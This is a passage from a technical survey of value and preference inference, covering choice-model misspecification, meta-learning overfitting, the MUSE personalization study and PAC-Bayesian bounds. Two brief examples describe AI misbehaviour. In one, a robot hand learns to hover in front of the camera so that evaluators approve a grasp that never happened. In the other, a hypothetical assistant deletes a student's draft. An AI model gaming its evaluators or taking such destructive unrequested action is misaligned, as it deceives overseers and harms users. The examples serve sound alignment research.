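Now let 1% of the training population be type C, who take the flight with fewer stops with probability 0.9, and shrink the other two groups in proportion. Types A and C agree on the seven menus where the cheap flight has fewer stops, so those menus cannot separate them. On each of the other three, the traveller's choice is nine times as likely from type C. The odds for C against A are therefore

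(0.01 / 0.792) × 9³ ≈ 9.2 to 1

and about 90% of the belief sits on the right type. If only one training traveller in a thousand had been type C, the figure would be about 48%, and a few more informative menus would settle the matter.

These numbers reflect a general bound. If a person's true type has share w in the prior, the Bayesian predictor's total expected extra loss, compared with a predictor that knew the type from the start, is at most log₂(1/w) bits, however many choices the person makes. That is 6.6 bits for a share of 1% and about 10 for 0.1%, but if the prior leaves the type out, the extra loss can be arbitrarily large. This is a good reason to include a few people of every type in the training population, provided that the network has the capacity to learn the rare types. But designers can deliberately add only the types they think of, and the designer in this example would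 have had to think of stops.

Ideally, a procedure would react to signs that a person is unlike anyone in its training, but ordinary meta-training doesn't encourage this. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as ambiguity-neutral, which means they act in a new situation as though the uncertainty were of a known kind. People tend to be more wary when they don't know the odds. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that produce this wariness, and the resulting agents showed it in classic decision-making experiments. A travel assistant with the same tendency might ask the traveller who dislikes stops a question before booking anything, although recognizing an unfamiliar kind of person is much harder than recognizing an unfamiliar gamble.

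### Separating wants from mistakes

The ten choices could also come from a thrifty traveller who made three mistakes because the booking page showed the flight with fewer stops in bold type. As long as the page stays the same, this traveller and the stop-averse one will always make the same choices, but the thrifty traveller would be better off with a plainer page and the stop-averse one with a nonstop flight.

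Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R expresses what the person wants, and the planner p, which includes all of the person's biases and errors, turns R into the behaviour π = p(R). Their first theorem states that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores R and always produces π, which proves the theorem.

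Observing more behaviour doesn't resolve the planner ambiguity, because the theorem already assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. The better-known ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning are easier to deal with. Doubling every reward, for instance, is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is best, and watching an error-free person in enough different environments removes most other doubts. The planner ambiguity is also serious, because whatever policy a system adopts on the person's behalf, under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour, that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

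Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simple ones, and one might expect a planner that ignores everything to lose on that count. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. At least three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

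- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
- The person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

A few lines of code can build each of these from the behaviour itself. Any sensible explanation (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R) that is barely longer, in which the person wants the opposite of R but acts in ways that defeat that goal. For the traveller, the mirror image is someone who loves stops and reliably fails to get them.

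The claim that the sensible explanation is noticeably longer than the absurd ones has weaker support, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. The paper argues that a sensible explanation must specify the size of each bias, down to why an irrelevant number shifts people's bids more for chocolate than for wine, and must settle questions of rationality on which cultures and individuals disagree. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages the paper calls reasonable. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

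Yet people tell wants from mistakes every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Their result therefore means that value inference needs some input besides behaviour, not that it is hopeless. In a meta-learned procedure, much of that input comes from the training population. If the simulated travellers slip at random, a procedure trained on them will tend to interpret a patterned deviation as a want, because no slip in its training had a pattern. If many of them are misled by bold type, it will tend to treat the same deviation as a mistake. Either assumption may be reasonable, but it may have entered the procedure without anyone choosing it.

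### Learning the mistakes from data

A designer who distrusts every hand-written choice model might try to learn one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) motivates this idea with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A system that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards could instead conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

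The researchers simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations or took elaborate detours to avoid them, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping off course. Each kind came in a version with random errors and one without. A neural network stood in for the planner p, predicting a person's moves from a grid and a reward function. Because the network was differentiable, the researchers could also infer a reward by adjusting it until the predicted moves matched the observed ones.

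The researchers added assumptions to escape the impossibility result. All their methods assumed that a person plans the same way on similar grids. One method also received 7,000 examples that specified what the person wanted. It learned the planner from these, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 further cases. Another method had no known rewards and assumed that people are close to rational. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and rewards together. The researchers scored each inferred reward by having a perfect planner pursue it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the planner obtained.

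| How the procedure modelled the person's planning | Share of maximum reward, average over the 12 kinds |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be rational with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned from cases with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about it because the neural network was a poor planner. On people who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, against 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning biases. Their full results are somewhat more favorable to learning. The exact algorithm did well on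 most of the people who made no random errors, but it earned less than 9% on two of the kinds who did, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve kinds of people. An exact algorithm that allowed for the right amount of random error would presumably have done much better. The networks are also from 2019, and stronger ones might close the gap.

The bottom row of the table matters most for meta-training. Without the initial assumption of near-rationality, the jointly trained network was the best predictor. It predicted 72.4% of the moves of people who planned perfectly, on new grids where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. But the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. This figure was identical for all twelve kinds of person, which suggests that the inferred rewards contained almost no information about the person. The exact algorithm predicted only 25.7% of the moves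 but recovered nearly all of the reward. Its accuracy was low partly because several moves are often equally good, and the algorithm cannot predict which one the person will pick. Even so, anyone who had chosen between these procedures by their accuracy on held-back behaviour would have picked the one that was much worse at inferring rewards.

The researchers acknowledge that everyone in these experiments was simulated. This was necessary because only a simulated person has a known true reward to score against. The assumption that biases carry over between tasks is also harder to justify for real people, who may have separate rules of thumb for money, food and travel. The researchers suggest meta-learning a prior over planners as a possible next step, which would bring this work close to the procedures now used for language models.

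### How much a wrong choice model matters

No choice model of human beings will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right one gives nearly right estimates. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find that in the worst case it does not, but they are more hopeful about cases they consider realistic.

In the worst case, a model of how people choose can be almost exactly right and still lead to badly wrong inferences about what a person wants. For any assumed choice model, any set of recorded choices from a continuous range of actions, and any margin ε, however small, Hong and colleagues construct a person who stays within ε of the model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, in every situation and for every possible set of wants. The recorded choices are this person's most likely ones, but the squared distance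 between the inferred and true wants is more than half the largest possible. The constructed person is attracted to the exact actions in the record and otherwise matches the model. Because the actions are continuous, each attraction can be so narrow that it barely affects the divergence. Hong and colleagues regard such a person as contrived, which seems fair, since few people love one exact steering angle and are indifferent to those next to it.

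The milder result needs an assumption that excludes such people. Roughly, as someone's desire for a thing grows, an option that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, wanting chocolate more should never make them switch to vanilla. Formally, the logarithm of the probability of each choice must curve downwards as a function of the wants θ, with a curvature of at least c. The expected error then satisfies

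E‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and the assumed choice model

where the average runs over the situations the person actually gets into. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so improving the choice model reliably tightens the guarantee.

How reassuring this is depends on c, and the condition is hard to meet for comparisons between answers or flights. A single comparison reveals only the difference in reward between two options. Changing several weights at once can leave that difference unchanged, and the probability is flat in those directions, so no positive c exists. A version of the condition averaged over many different comparisons might still work, and the authors expect weaker assumptions to suffice. The bounds can also be very loose. For people who undervalue the future, the paper bounds the divergence by a formula that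 depends on how heavily they discount later rewards. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, the bound is 800, too large to guarantee anything useful.

The experiments give better grounds for optimism than the formula does. On small grids and in a game about landing a spacecraft, the researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning to play. In all of these simulations, small errors in the choice model produced small errors in the inferred goal. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed choice model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play, the estimate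 of where the players wanted to land improved. But each experiment had only one unknown quantity, such as the position of the landing pad. The theory also assumes that enough correctly interpreted evidence would identify the true wants, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The researchers warn that somebody who relies on the bound where its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad estimates without noticing.

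A person's bias can even make their preferences easier to infer, if the observer models the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes on either side of it. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are, so their behaviour reveals nothing about which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from them.

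### Known wants and recorded choices

In meta-training on simulated travellers, the designer knows what each traveller wants and can train and score a procedure on those wants directly. But the procedure's success depends on how the simulator turns wants into choices. A procedure that recovers 98% of simulated wants has learned to invert that choice model. If bold type distracts real travellers but never simulated ones, even a perfect score in simulation can't show how the procedure will interpret the distraction.

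Real people have realistic habits, but their records contain only choices, so the outer loop can reward a procedure only for predicting held-back choices. The distracted thrifty traveller and the stop-averse one make identical held-back choices, so training on such data never rewards a procedure for telling them apart. Cai and colleagues reported this kind of predictive accuracy on PRISM, around 65% for unseen users. Such results are useful for showing that a method predicts which answers people pick, but they cannot show that it recovered what those people value. Asking people directly provides another kind of evidence, though their answers don't always match their choices.

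The difference is harmless when an assistant only has to predict which flight a traveller will pick next from the same page. It matters when a system is meant to choose better than the person would have, or to act in situations the person has never faced, because the system then has to separate the behaviour it should preserve from the behaviour it should correct. These are also the uses where people most want a system that has learned their values.

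Designers can change the conditions under which mistakes occur, for instance by showing the traveller ten menus without bold type. If the traveller then takes the cheapest flight every time, distraction is the better explanation for the earlier choices. This inference assumes that bold type affects the traveller's mistakes but not what the traveller wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that every experiment needs some assumption of this sort, but this one is modest, and anyone can inspect it, unlike the assumptions hidden in a simulated population. Experimenters can also pay people to score points in a game. They would then know roughly what the players want and could learn the players' typical errors from how they play. This would be a human version of the method of Shah and colleagues that used known rewards, and it would depend on people making the same errors in a game as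 in the rest of their lives.

### Beliefs and reasons as further evidence

Some apparent mistakes are reasonable choices based on false beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to include these beliefs in the inference. They start from a well-known failure in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and the evaluators approved because they believed it had grasped the ball. A system that treats this as approval of what the hand actually did learns to hover. If the system also models what the evaluators believed, it can attribute their approval to grasping and learn from the same mistaken rating that they wanted the ball grasped.

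In their formal version, a person cares about a set of features, and R lists how much the person likes each. An event ξ really has the feature strengths λ(ξ), but a person who observes o believes in the strengths ε(o):

true value = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩

feedback = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

If λ and ε are known, the feedback constrains R, and R gives the true value even of events that the person misjudged. The method can fail when the person's beliefs don't vary enough. Suppose evaluators always believe that a grasp is both firm and gentle, or neither. Their ratings then depend only on the sum of the rewards for firmness and gentleness, so the ratings can't determine the value of a grasp that is firm but rough. The ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs across all observations span every combination of features that can occur.

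Nobody has a full list of what a given person believes, or even of the features they think in. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the exact one, as long as it can express everything the exact one can and its own ambiguity disappears. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models. The work is theoretical, and it assumes people can report their evaluations as exact numbers. It also moves part of the difficulty from inferring what people want to inferring what they believe, since an evaluator who approves of a hovering hand may falsely believe it is grasping or may actually like hovering. In this case the first explanation is obviously right, and evidence about what the evaluators could see would confirm it. For moral or political judgements, evidence about beliefs may be harder to get.

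The other reply is to use values the procedure has already inferred as evidence about the rest. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about many things they never get a chance to act on. Few people have ever shown by their behaviour that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but anyone can predict this, even about a stranger, by knowing that people value their health. He calls the task of extending known values to such cases the value generalization problem. Using data from similar people to predict what someone values works for music, where millions of listeners have left records, but he thinks it will fail for unprecedented events, where no records exist. Meta-learning across a population is this kind of prediction unless the procedure also learns how values depend on one another.

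His proposal separates what a person values for its own sake from what the person values as a means. The total value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the value of o in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some further outcome x. Suppose that Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth −8 − (−20) = 12 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. If she came to think that the vaccine did nothing, its value would fall to zero. The inference also runs in the other direction, so that seeing Miriam get vaccinated is evidence that she wants to avoid flu. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could instead conclude that she likes being vaccinated, and would then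 have no basis for predicting what else she might do to stay healthy.

This offers some protection against gaps in the training population, because a procedure that models why people want things can predict wants that no training user displayed. It does less to resolve the planner ambiguity. Inferring means from ends assumes that people pursue their ends sensibly, which is itself a choice model, and the procedure still needs a source for the values people hold for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx provides an argument and a formula but no experiment. He also leaves open what a system should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. A procedure that modelled beliefs as well as wants could recognize this smoker, but its designers would still have to decide whether it should serve what the smoker wants now or what the smoker would want if better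 informed.

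## Meta-overfitting and procedures that ignore the individual

A procedure can score very well on its training population without having learned to infer anything about a new person. This is meta-overfitting, and it takes two forms. In memorization, the procedure predicts people's choices without using their support sets. In learner overfitting, it uses them, but in a way that works only for the people it was trained on.

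### High training scores without adaptation

Suppose a designer meta-trains a flight assistant on 50 travellers, each with a different home airport. The traveller from Oslo always flies nonstop, and the traveller from Lisbon always takes the cheapest flight. Every menu shows the departure airport, so the network can memorise the preference that goes with each airport and predict every held-back choice correctly without using the support set. When a traveller arrives from Vienna, the network has no stored preference to use, and training never required it to infer one from a person's choices. Another traveller from Oslo may fare worse, because the network will predict nonstop flights whatever that person has chosen.

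Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, define complete memorization by the condition

I(ŷ ; D | x, θ) = 0

where D is the support set, x is the new question, θ stands for the trained parameters and ŷ is the prediction. The condition means that once the question and the parameters are fixed, the support set has no influence on the answer. Their closest example to value inference is a system that suggests prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and medical history. If it can work out from the symptoms which training patient it is dealing with, it has no need of the history. For new patients it is then no better than a model trained on everyone's data pooled together. In preference learning, the equivalent is a single reward model.

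The proof that training pushes a system towards Bayes' rule doesn't rule out this failure, which comes from treating 50 travellers as if they were everyone. The airport identifies each of them with certainty, so an ideal Bayesian predictor for this population would ignore their choices too.

If the menus no longer include the airports, the network has to use the support set, but it can use it only to identify the traveller. If the Oslo traveller's five choices differ from everyone else's, the network can match them to a stored record and recall what that traveller chose later. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) calls this learner overfitting. A new traveller's choices match no record, so the prediction may be little better than a guess.

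Comparing accuracy before and after the inner loop helps to tell these cases apart:

| | Training people, before adapting | Training people, after adapting | New people, after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | High | High | Low |
| Learner overfitting | Low | High | Low |
| Successful adaptation | Low | High | High |

A system's design doesn't determine which of these will happen. Rajendran and colleagues trained the same system twice on the same photo-sorting tasks, changing only the random seed. One run resulted in memorization and the other in learner overfitting.

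### Why agreement invites memorization

A set of tasks is mutually exclusive if no single function can solve them all. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of one task that labels dogs 0 and cats 1 and another that labels cats 0 and dogs 1. A photo of a dog isn't enough to determine the right label, so the system has to use the support set. Predicting one traveller's choices and predicting another's are mutually exclusive tasks in the same way if the two choose differently from the same menu.

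Most people agree about many things. Suppose travellers all make the same choice on 90% of menus and split evenly on the rest. A system that ignores the individual is right on the 90% and on half of the rest, so its accuracy is 95%. Perfect adaptation could add only five percentage points, so learning to adapt would improve the outer loop's objective only slightly. If everyone agreed about everything, ignoring the support set would do no harm. Yin and colleagues count memorization as a problem only when the support set contains information needed for good predictions.

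People can disagree sharply without the data showing it. People who chat with a language model write their own prompts, so two of them may never judge the same pair of answers. A large network could then fit everyone's recorded choices with one function of the prompt and the answers. Kim and Kim suggest that variational preference learning stopped using its personal vector partly because the reward decoder could already fit the choices from the full text of the prompt and answers.

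Yin and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, to measure how bad memorization can get. Each task showed one example of each of 20 characters and asked for the labels of new drawings. Normally the labels change from task to task, but here each character kept the same label. They used a standard method that learns a starting point and adapts it by small steps, as Meta Reward Modeling does. The resulting model was 99.2% accurate on training characters before adapting. On new characters it was only 7.8% accurate after adapting, while random guessing would score 5%.

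Memorization can be avoided, though. Rajendran and colleagues used only five characters per task with fixed labels, and by stopping training early they reached 98.1% accuracy on new characters. Shuffling the labels raised this only to 98.7%. They attribute the good result to having enough training data. Choosing when to stop requires measuring error on held-out tasks, because training error can be misleading. When Yin and colleagues trained networks to judge the orientation of objects, the runs that memorized had lower training error than the runs that learned to adapt.

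### A price on stored information

Yin and colleagues' remedy makes memorized answers expensive. It adds a penalty to the outer loop, which then minimizes

average query loss + β KL(q(θ) ‖ r(θ))

Here θ covers only the parameters that process the new question, so the penalty does not apply to the parameters that learn from the support set. Each penalized parameter has a bell-curve distribution, q, with a learned mean and variance, and r is a standard bell curve centred on zero. A network that stores a separate answer for every training task needs many precise parameter values, which move q far from r and raise the penalty. Reading the same information from the support set adds no penalty, so adaptation becomes the solution with the lower penalty.

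With this penalty, accuracy on new Omniglot characters rose from 7.8% to 83.3%, and accuracy on training characters before adaptation fell to 5%, which is chance. On the orientation task, the mean squared error for new objects fell from 5.39 to 2.26. Part of that second gain came from a weak baseline. Rajendran and colleagues found that another penalty, ordinary weight decay, had held back the original method, whose error was 3.74 without it.

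Applied to people, the penalty would discourage the network from storing both the tastes of individual training users and what people in general want. A procedure needs that general knowledge when a new person has supplied only two or three choices. A general fact improves predictions for everybody, so it helps more than an individual record that takes up the same amount of information, and a moderate β should remove the individual records first. Yin and colleagues found that too large a β left the network with too little information to do the task. A value-inference procedure trained that way would probably start with almost no expectations about anyone.

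Yin and colleagues also tried penalizing the information that flows from the question to the prediction, but this sometimes failed. The network could compute the answer first and pass only that through, which takes very little information if the answer is short. A choice between two options takes only one bit, so this penalty looks badly suited to preference data.

Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, took a more direct approach. They noticed that when a system memorizes, its adapted parameters are almost the same for every task, so they rewarded it for keeping them apart. But two people who want the same thing ought to have the same parameters, and this reward would push the system to give them different ones. Pan and colleagues partly address this by scaling the required distance to how different the tasks are. Applied to people,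 this requires a measure of how much two people differ, and the system would need that measure before it has inferred what either of them wants.

### Invented disagreement

Rajendran and colleagues change the data instead. For each training task they draw a random key ε and use it to alter the labels in the support set and the query set in the same way. With five classes, the key could be one of the 120 ways to assign five labels. The question alone no longer determines the answer, and the system has to recover the key from the support set. Under suitable conditions, the uncertainty about a label given only the question grows by exactly the entropy of the key:

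H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε)

One test used Mini-ImageNet, a set of photos in 100 classes, with five classes per task and one example of each. Accuracy on new classes was 30.2% when the groups of five and their labels never changed. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised it to 42.7%, and regrouping the classes as well raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from conflicting labels between tasks, and a smaller part from more varied groupings. Too much noise can hurt. On the orientation task, adding an arbitrary random number to every angle left the system unable to fit the data, but choosing from four fixed shifts worked.

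When people choose between two answers, the obvious key is a coin toss that reverses all of a person's choices or none of them. The support set then has to supply only one bit. The assistant with 50 stored airports could keep its list, check whether the support set looks reversed, and answer accordingly, still having learned nothing useful about a traveller from Vienna.

Reversal also changes the prior that the procedure learns. Suppose 95% of people prefer accurate answers to misleading ones, and everyone picks the option they like less 10% of the time. A new person picks a misleading answer once. A procedure trained on the real population should still assign a 68% probability that this person prefers accuracy. If the designer reverses the preferences of half the training people, the two preferences become equally common, and the same choice leaves only a 10% probability that the person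 prefers accuracy. Nearly all the training people who prefer misleading answers would also have their other preferences reversed, so a single mistaken choice would shift the procedure's predictions about unrelated matters too.

More evidence reduces the distortion. After two more choices of the accurate answer, the probabilities are 99.4% and 90%. A designer could also reverse only one person in 20. That would keep the share who prefer accuracy at about 90%, but the support set would then need to supply only about 0.29 bits. Rajendran and colleagues warn that meta-training can build bias into the learning process, so that even an unbiased support set leads to a biased result. They add that this bias may be hard to detect.

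Simulated populations often contain invented disagreement already. In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, every simulated traveller is matched by another with exactly opposite preferences. No procedure can do well without using the traveller's choices, but an ideal one would start from a prior in which liking high prices is as common as disliking them.

Kim and Kim used invented people more cautiously. For each simulated user, they created an opposite with every choice reversed, and trained the encoder to give the pair personal vectors pointing in opposite directions. They trained the reward decoder only on the original choices, so the opposites could not lead it to treat reversed tastes as common. With four types of user, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.6%, while a single reward model reached 57.1%.

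### The MUSE study

*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested meta-learning in a system that adapts only through text. The system, MUSE, uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model whose parameters never change. In the inner loop, the model follows a shared instruction to turn up to 24 of a person's past decisions into a short persona with a summary, examples and rules. It then answers new questions with the persona in its prompt. In the outer loop, the model reviews cases where personas led to wrong predictions and rewrites the shared instruction. At the end, the system keeps the version that scores best on a separate group of validation users.

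One task was to predict which of 15 categories a person would assign to a news article. The other was to predict how many stars, from one to five, a person would give in a product review. Each task had 40 training users, 30 validation users and 200 test users, with no overlap.

| What the model received about the test user | News: accuracy | Ratings: average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.5% | 0.500 |
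| Persona of a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Persona, separate hand-written instruction | 74.5% | 0.450 |
| Persona, MUSE's starting instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Persona, instruction trained on mismatched users | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| Persona, trained instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| The 20 most relevant past decisions, word for word | 79.0% | 0.250 |

Meta-training did not help. The trained instruction did slightly worse than the one it started from, though the difference is well within chance. It was also not significantly better than an instruction trained on mismatched users, where each training persona came from one person's history and was tested on questions from another's. Training had mostly put the instruction into a structured format and added general advice, such as to focus on stable preferences. For 80% of test users on the news task, the predictions from these three instructions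 were either all right or all wrong.

Averaged over nine versions of the system, scores were about 9 points higher on the validation users than on the test users. The version with the best validation score, 87.2%, reached only 75.5% on the test. Byrne and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting on a small validation group. Different questions may also explain some of it, since the validation questions came from people's own histories, while each test user supplied one separate benchmark question. Adding training users or using longer histories did not steadily improve results.

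Plain retrieval clearly performed best on the rating task. Showing the model 20 relevant past ratings cut the average error from 0.425 stars to 0.250, a difference far too large to be chance. The histories therefore contained useful information about individuals, and the language model could use it without meta-training. A short persona probably loses details such as how strict a person is with stars.

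### Giving the procedure the wrong person's evidence

Byrne and colleagues also asked whether the score that guided training could detect personalization at all. They used a mismatched-user test, which works as follows:

1. Give the procedure each person's own evidence and score its predictions of that person's held-back choices.
2. Reassign the evidence so that everyone gets somebody else's.
3. Run the procedure again on the same held-back choices.
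4. Compare the two scores. If the score doesn't fall, the procedure is making no measurable use of what is particular to the person.

On the validation users, accuracy for news fell from 83.3% to 80.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and the rating score barely changed. Byrne and colleagues conclude that the training score did not depend on whether the evidence belonged to the right person, so it could not, even in principle, have trained the system to adapt.

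That conclusion is too strong. The test used 30 people with two questions each, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 5 points to a fall of nearly 12. Among the 200 test users, a random stranger's persona scored 8 points lower on news than a persona made from the user's own history with the hand-written instruction, so the model did respond to whose evidence it received. The results better support the finding that training failed to improve the instruction.

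A fall in the score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a stranger's history usually covers different subjects as well as reflecting different tastes (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026, *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*). They studied a version of the same news task, using a language model with fixed parameters and a trained add-on that compresses six past articles into eight vectors. A random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but a model trained without any history was only 2.3 points worse than one given the right history. Most of the fall therefore came from adding misleading evidence rather than losing useful evidence.

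The fall was smaller when the substituted history was closer to the person's own. It was 3.6 points with a similar user's history and 0.9 points with an artificial history matched on news categories and wording. Category labels without article text reproduced 86% of the gap between a person's own history and a random one.

Romanova and colleagues then repeated the comparison with users who were not in the training data. For these users, the model scored only 0.65 points higher with their own history than with a similar user's (interval −1.1 to 2.2), compared with 3.2 points for training users. Using a random history instead of their own still lowered the score by 7.9 points, which alone would suggest strong personalization. One explanation is that the model partly used histories to identify training users. In another experiment, they trained a model with each user permanently assigned a similar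 user's history. It scored almost as well as the normal model, and giving it people's own histories made it worse. As they note, this could mean that the model recognized the assigned histories or that it had learned their typical content.

A mismatched-user test is therefore most informative when it uses new people, replaces them with substitutes who resemble them, and includes a model trained without personal evidence for comparison. When testing inferences about values, a good substitute would be someone who faces the same decisions but has different priorities.

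### Results from methods that update weights

The MUSE study covers one language model, two tasks and a few dozen training users, and it changes only prompts. The tasks, sorting news into categories and giving products star ratings, are also very different from inferring values. On news, the trained instruction could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 points better than the starting one to 6.5 points worse, so the study would not have detected a small real improvement.

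Meta Reward Modeling, which updates numerical weights, produced gains of about that size. It beat a single reward model by one to two points for people who were not in its training data, and on PRISM this advantage disappeared without the meta-learning. Cai and colleagues averaged their results over 20 random divisions of people into training and new users, which makes such small gains easier to detect.

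A shortage of training users cannot fully explain the difference from MUSE. On Reddit TLDR, Cai and colleagues trained on only 20 annotators, half as many as in the MUSE study, and still improved on the single model for new annotators. But each of those annotators supplied 100 comparisons, and the outer loop could adjust the reward functions themselves, whereas MUSE could only reword an instruction for a model that could already learn from examples.

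*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also suggests that adding text alone has limits, since putting user profiles directly into the input made reward models less accurate. The researchers then fine-tuned models specifically to use the profiles. For Meta Reward Modeling, a mismatched-user test with similar users would show how much of the one-point gain on PRISM depends on the individual's own choices and how much on a better starting point for everyone.

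## What generalization bounds guarantee about new people

The MUSE study trained on 40 people per task, and Cai and colleagues trained on as few as 20. Learning theory offers a way to work out how many people would be enough. A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse a system does on new cases than on the cases used to train or score it. Because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance, the limit holds only with some chosen probability, such as 95%. Theorists call these results PAC bounds, short for "probably approximately correct".

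### People as draws from an environment

Most bounds for meta-learning use a setting that Baxter (2000) proposed in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. An environment is a collection of possible tasks, with a probability of meeting each one. In value inference, each task is a person. The trainers draw m people from the environment and collect n examples from each. Most results in this field depend on the setting's assumption that every future user is another independent draw from the same environment.

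In Baxter's version, the outer loop chooses a set of candidate predictors and the inner loop picks one of them for each person. In a reward-feature model, for example, the features determine the set, and each list of coefficients defines one member. Within-task error occurs because a person's few choices may point to the wrong candidate, and it shrinks as each person supplies more examples. Between-task error occurs because a set that suits the m training people may suit others badly. It shrinks only with more training people, because more examples from the same people don't show whether the set suits anyone else.

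Training on many people also reduces the number of examples each person has to supply. For features computed by a neural network, Baxter shows that the number needed per person scales roughly as a + b/m, where m is the number of people, a is the number of examples needed if the right features were already known, and b measures how complicated the features could be. If a is 20 and b is 10,000, ten people would each have to supply about 1,020 examples, while 1,000 people would each have to supply only about 30.

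That calculation leaves out enormous constants. Baxter's main theorem can guarantee, with 95% probability, that the average loss on new people is within 0.1 of the training loss. But even in the simplest possible case, the theorem's formula gives a sample size of about 130,000 people with 6,400 examples each. That much data is sufficient, and probably far more than necessary. The theorem is more useful for showing which kind of data reduces which kind of error.

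### PAC-Bayesian bounds

Baxter's theorem has to cover every set the outer loop might have chosen, so its size depends on the whole family of possibilities. A PAC-Bayesian bound depends on how far the data moved the system from a starting point. The trainers fix a prior P, a probability distribution over predictors, before seeing any data. Training turns it into another distribution, Q. For a single task with n examples and a loss between 0 and 1,

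true loss ≤ training loss + √[(KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

with probability at least 1 − δ. A system that has moved a long way to fit its data has a large divergence KL(Q ‖ P), and so a weak guarantee.

In meta-learning, the outer loop learns the prior, so the prior can't be fixed in advance. In *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, Pentina and Lampert (2013) instead start with a distribution over priors, called the hyperprior, and update it using the training tasks. Their bound has one penalty for how far training changed the general expectations about tasks, and another for how far each task's own data moved its estimate. If each person is a task, the first penalty vanishes with unlimited people and the second with unlimited examples per person, but unlimited data of one kind may not remove the other penalty.

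Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, tightened the result by putting the divergences under a square root:

loss on new people ≤ average training loss
+ average over people i of √[(D + Dᵢ + ln(2mn/δ)) / 2(n − 1)]
+ √[(D + ln(2m/δ)) / 2(m − 1)]

D is how far training moved the hyperprior, and Dᵢ is how far person i's examples moved the estimate for that person. A computer can evaluate everything on the right-hand side, so Amit and Meir could train neural networks to minimize it.

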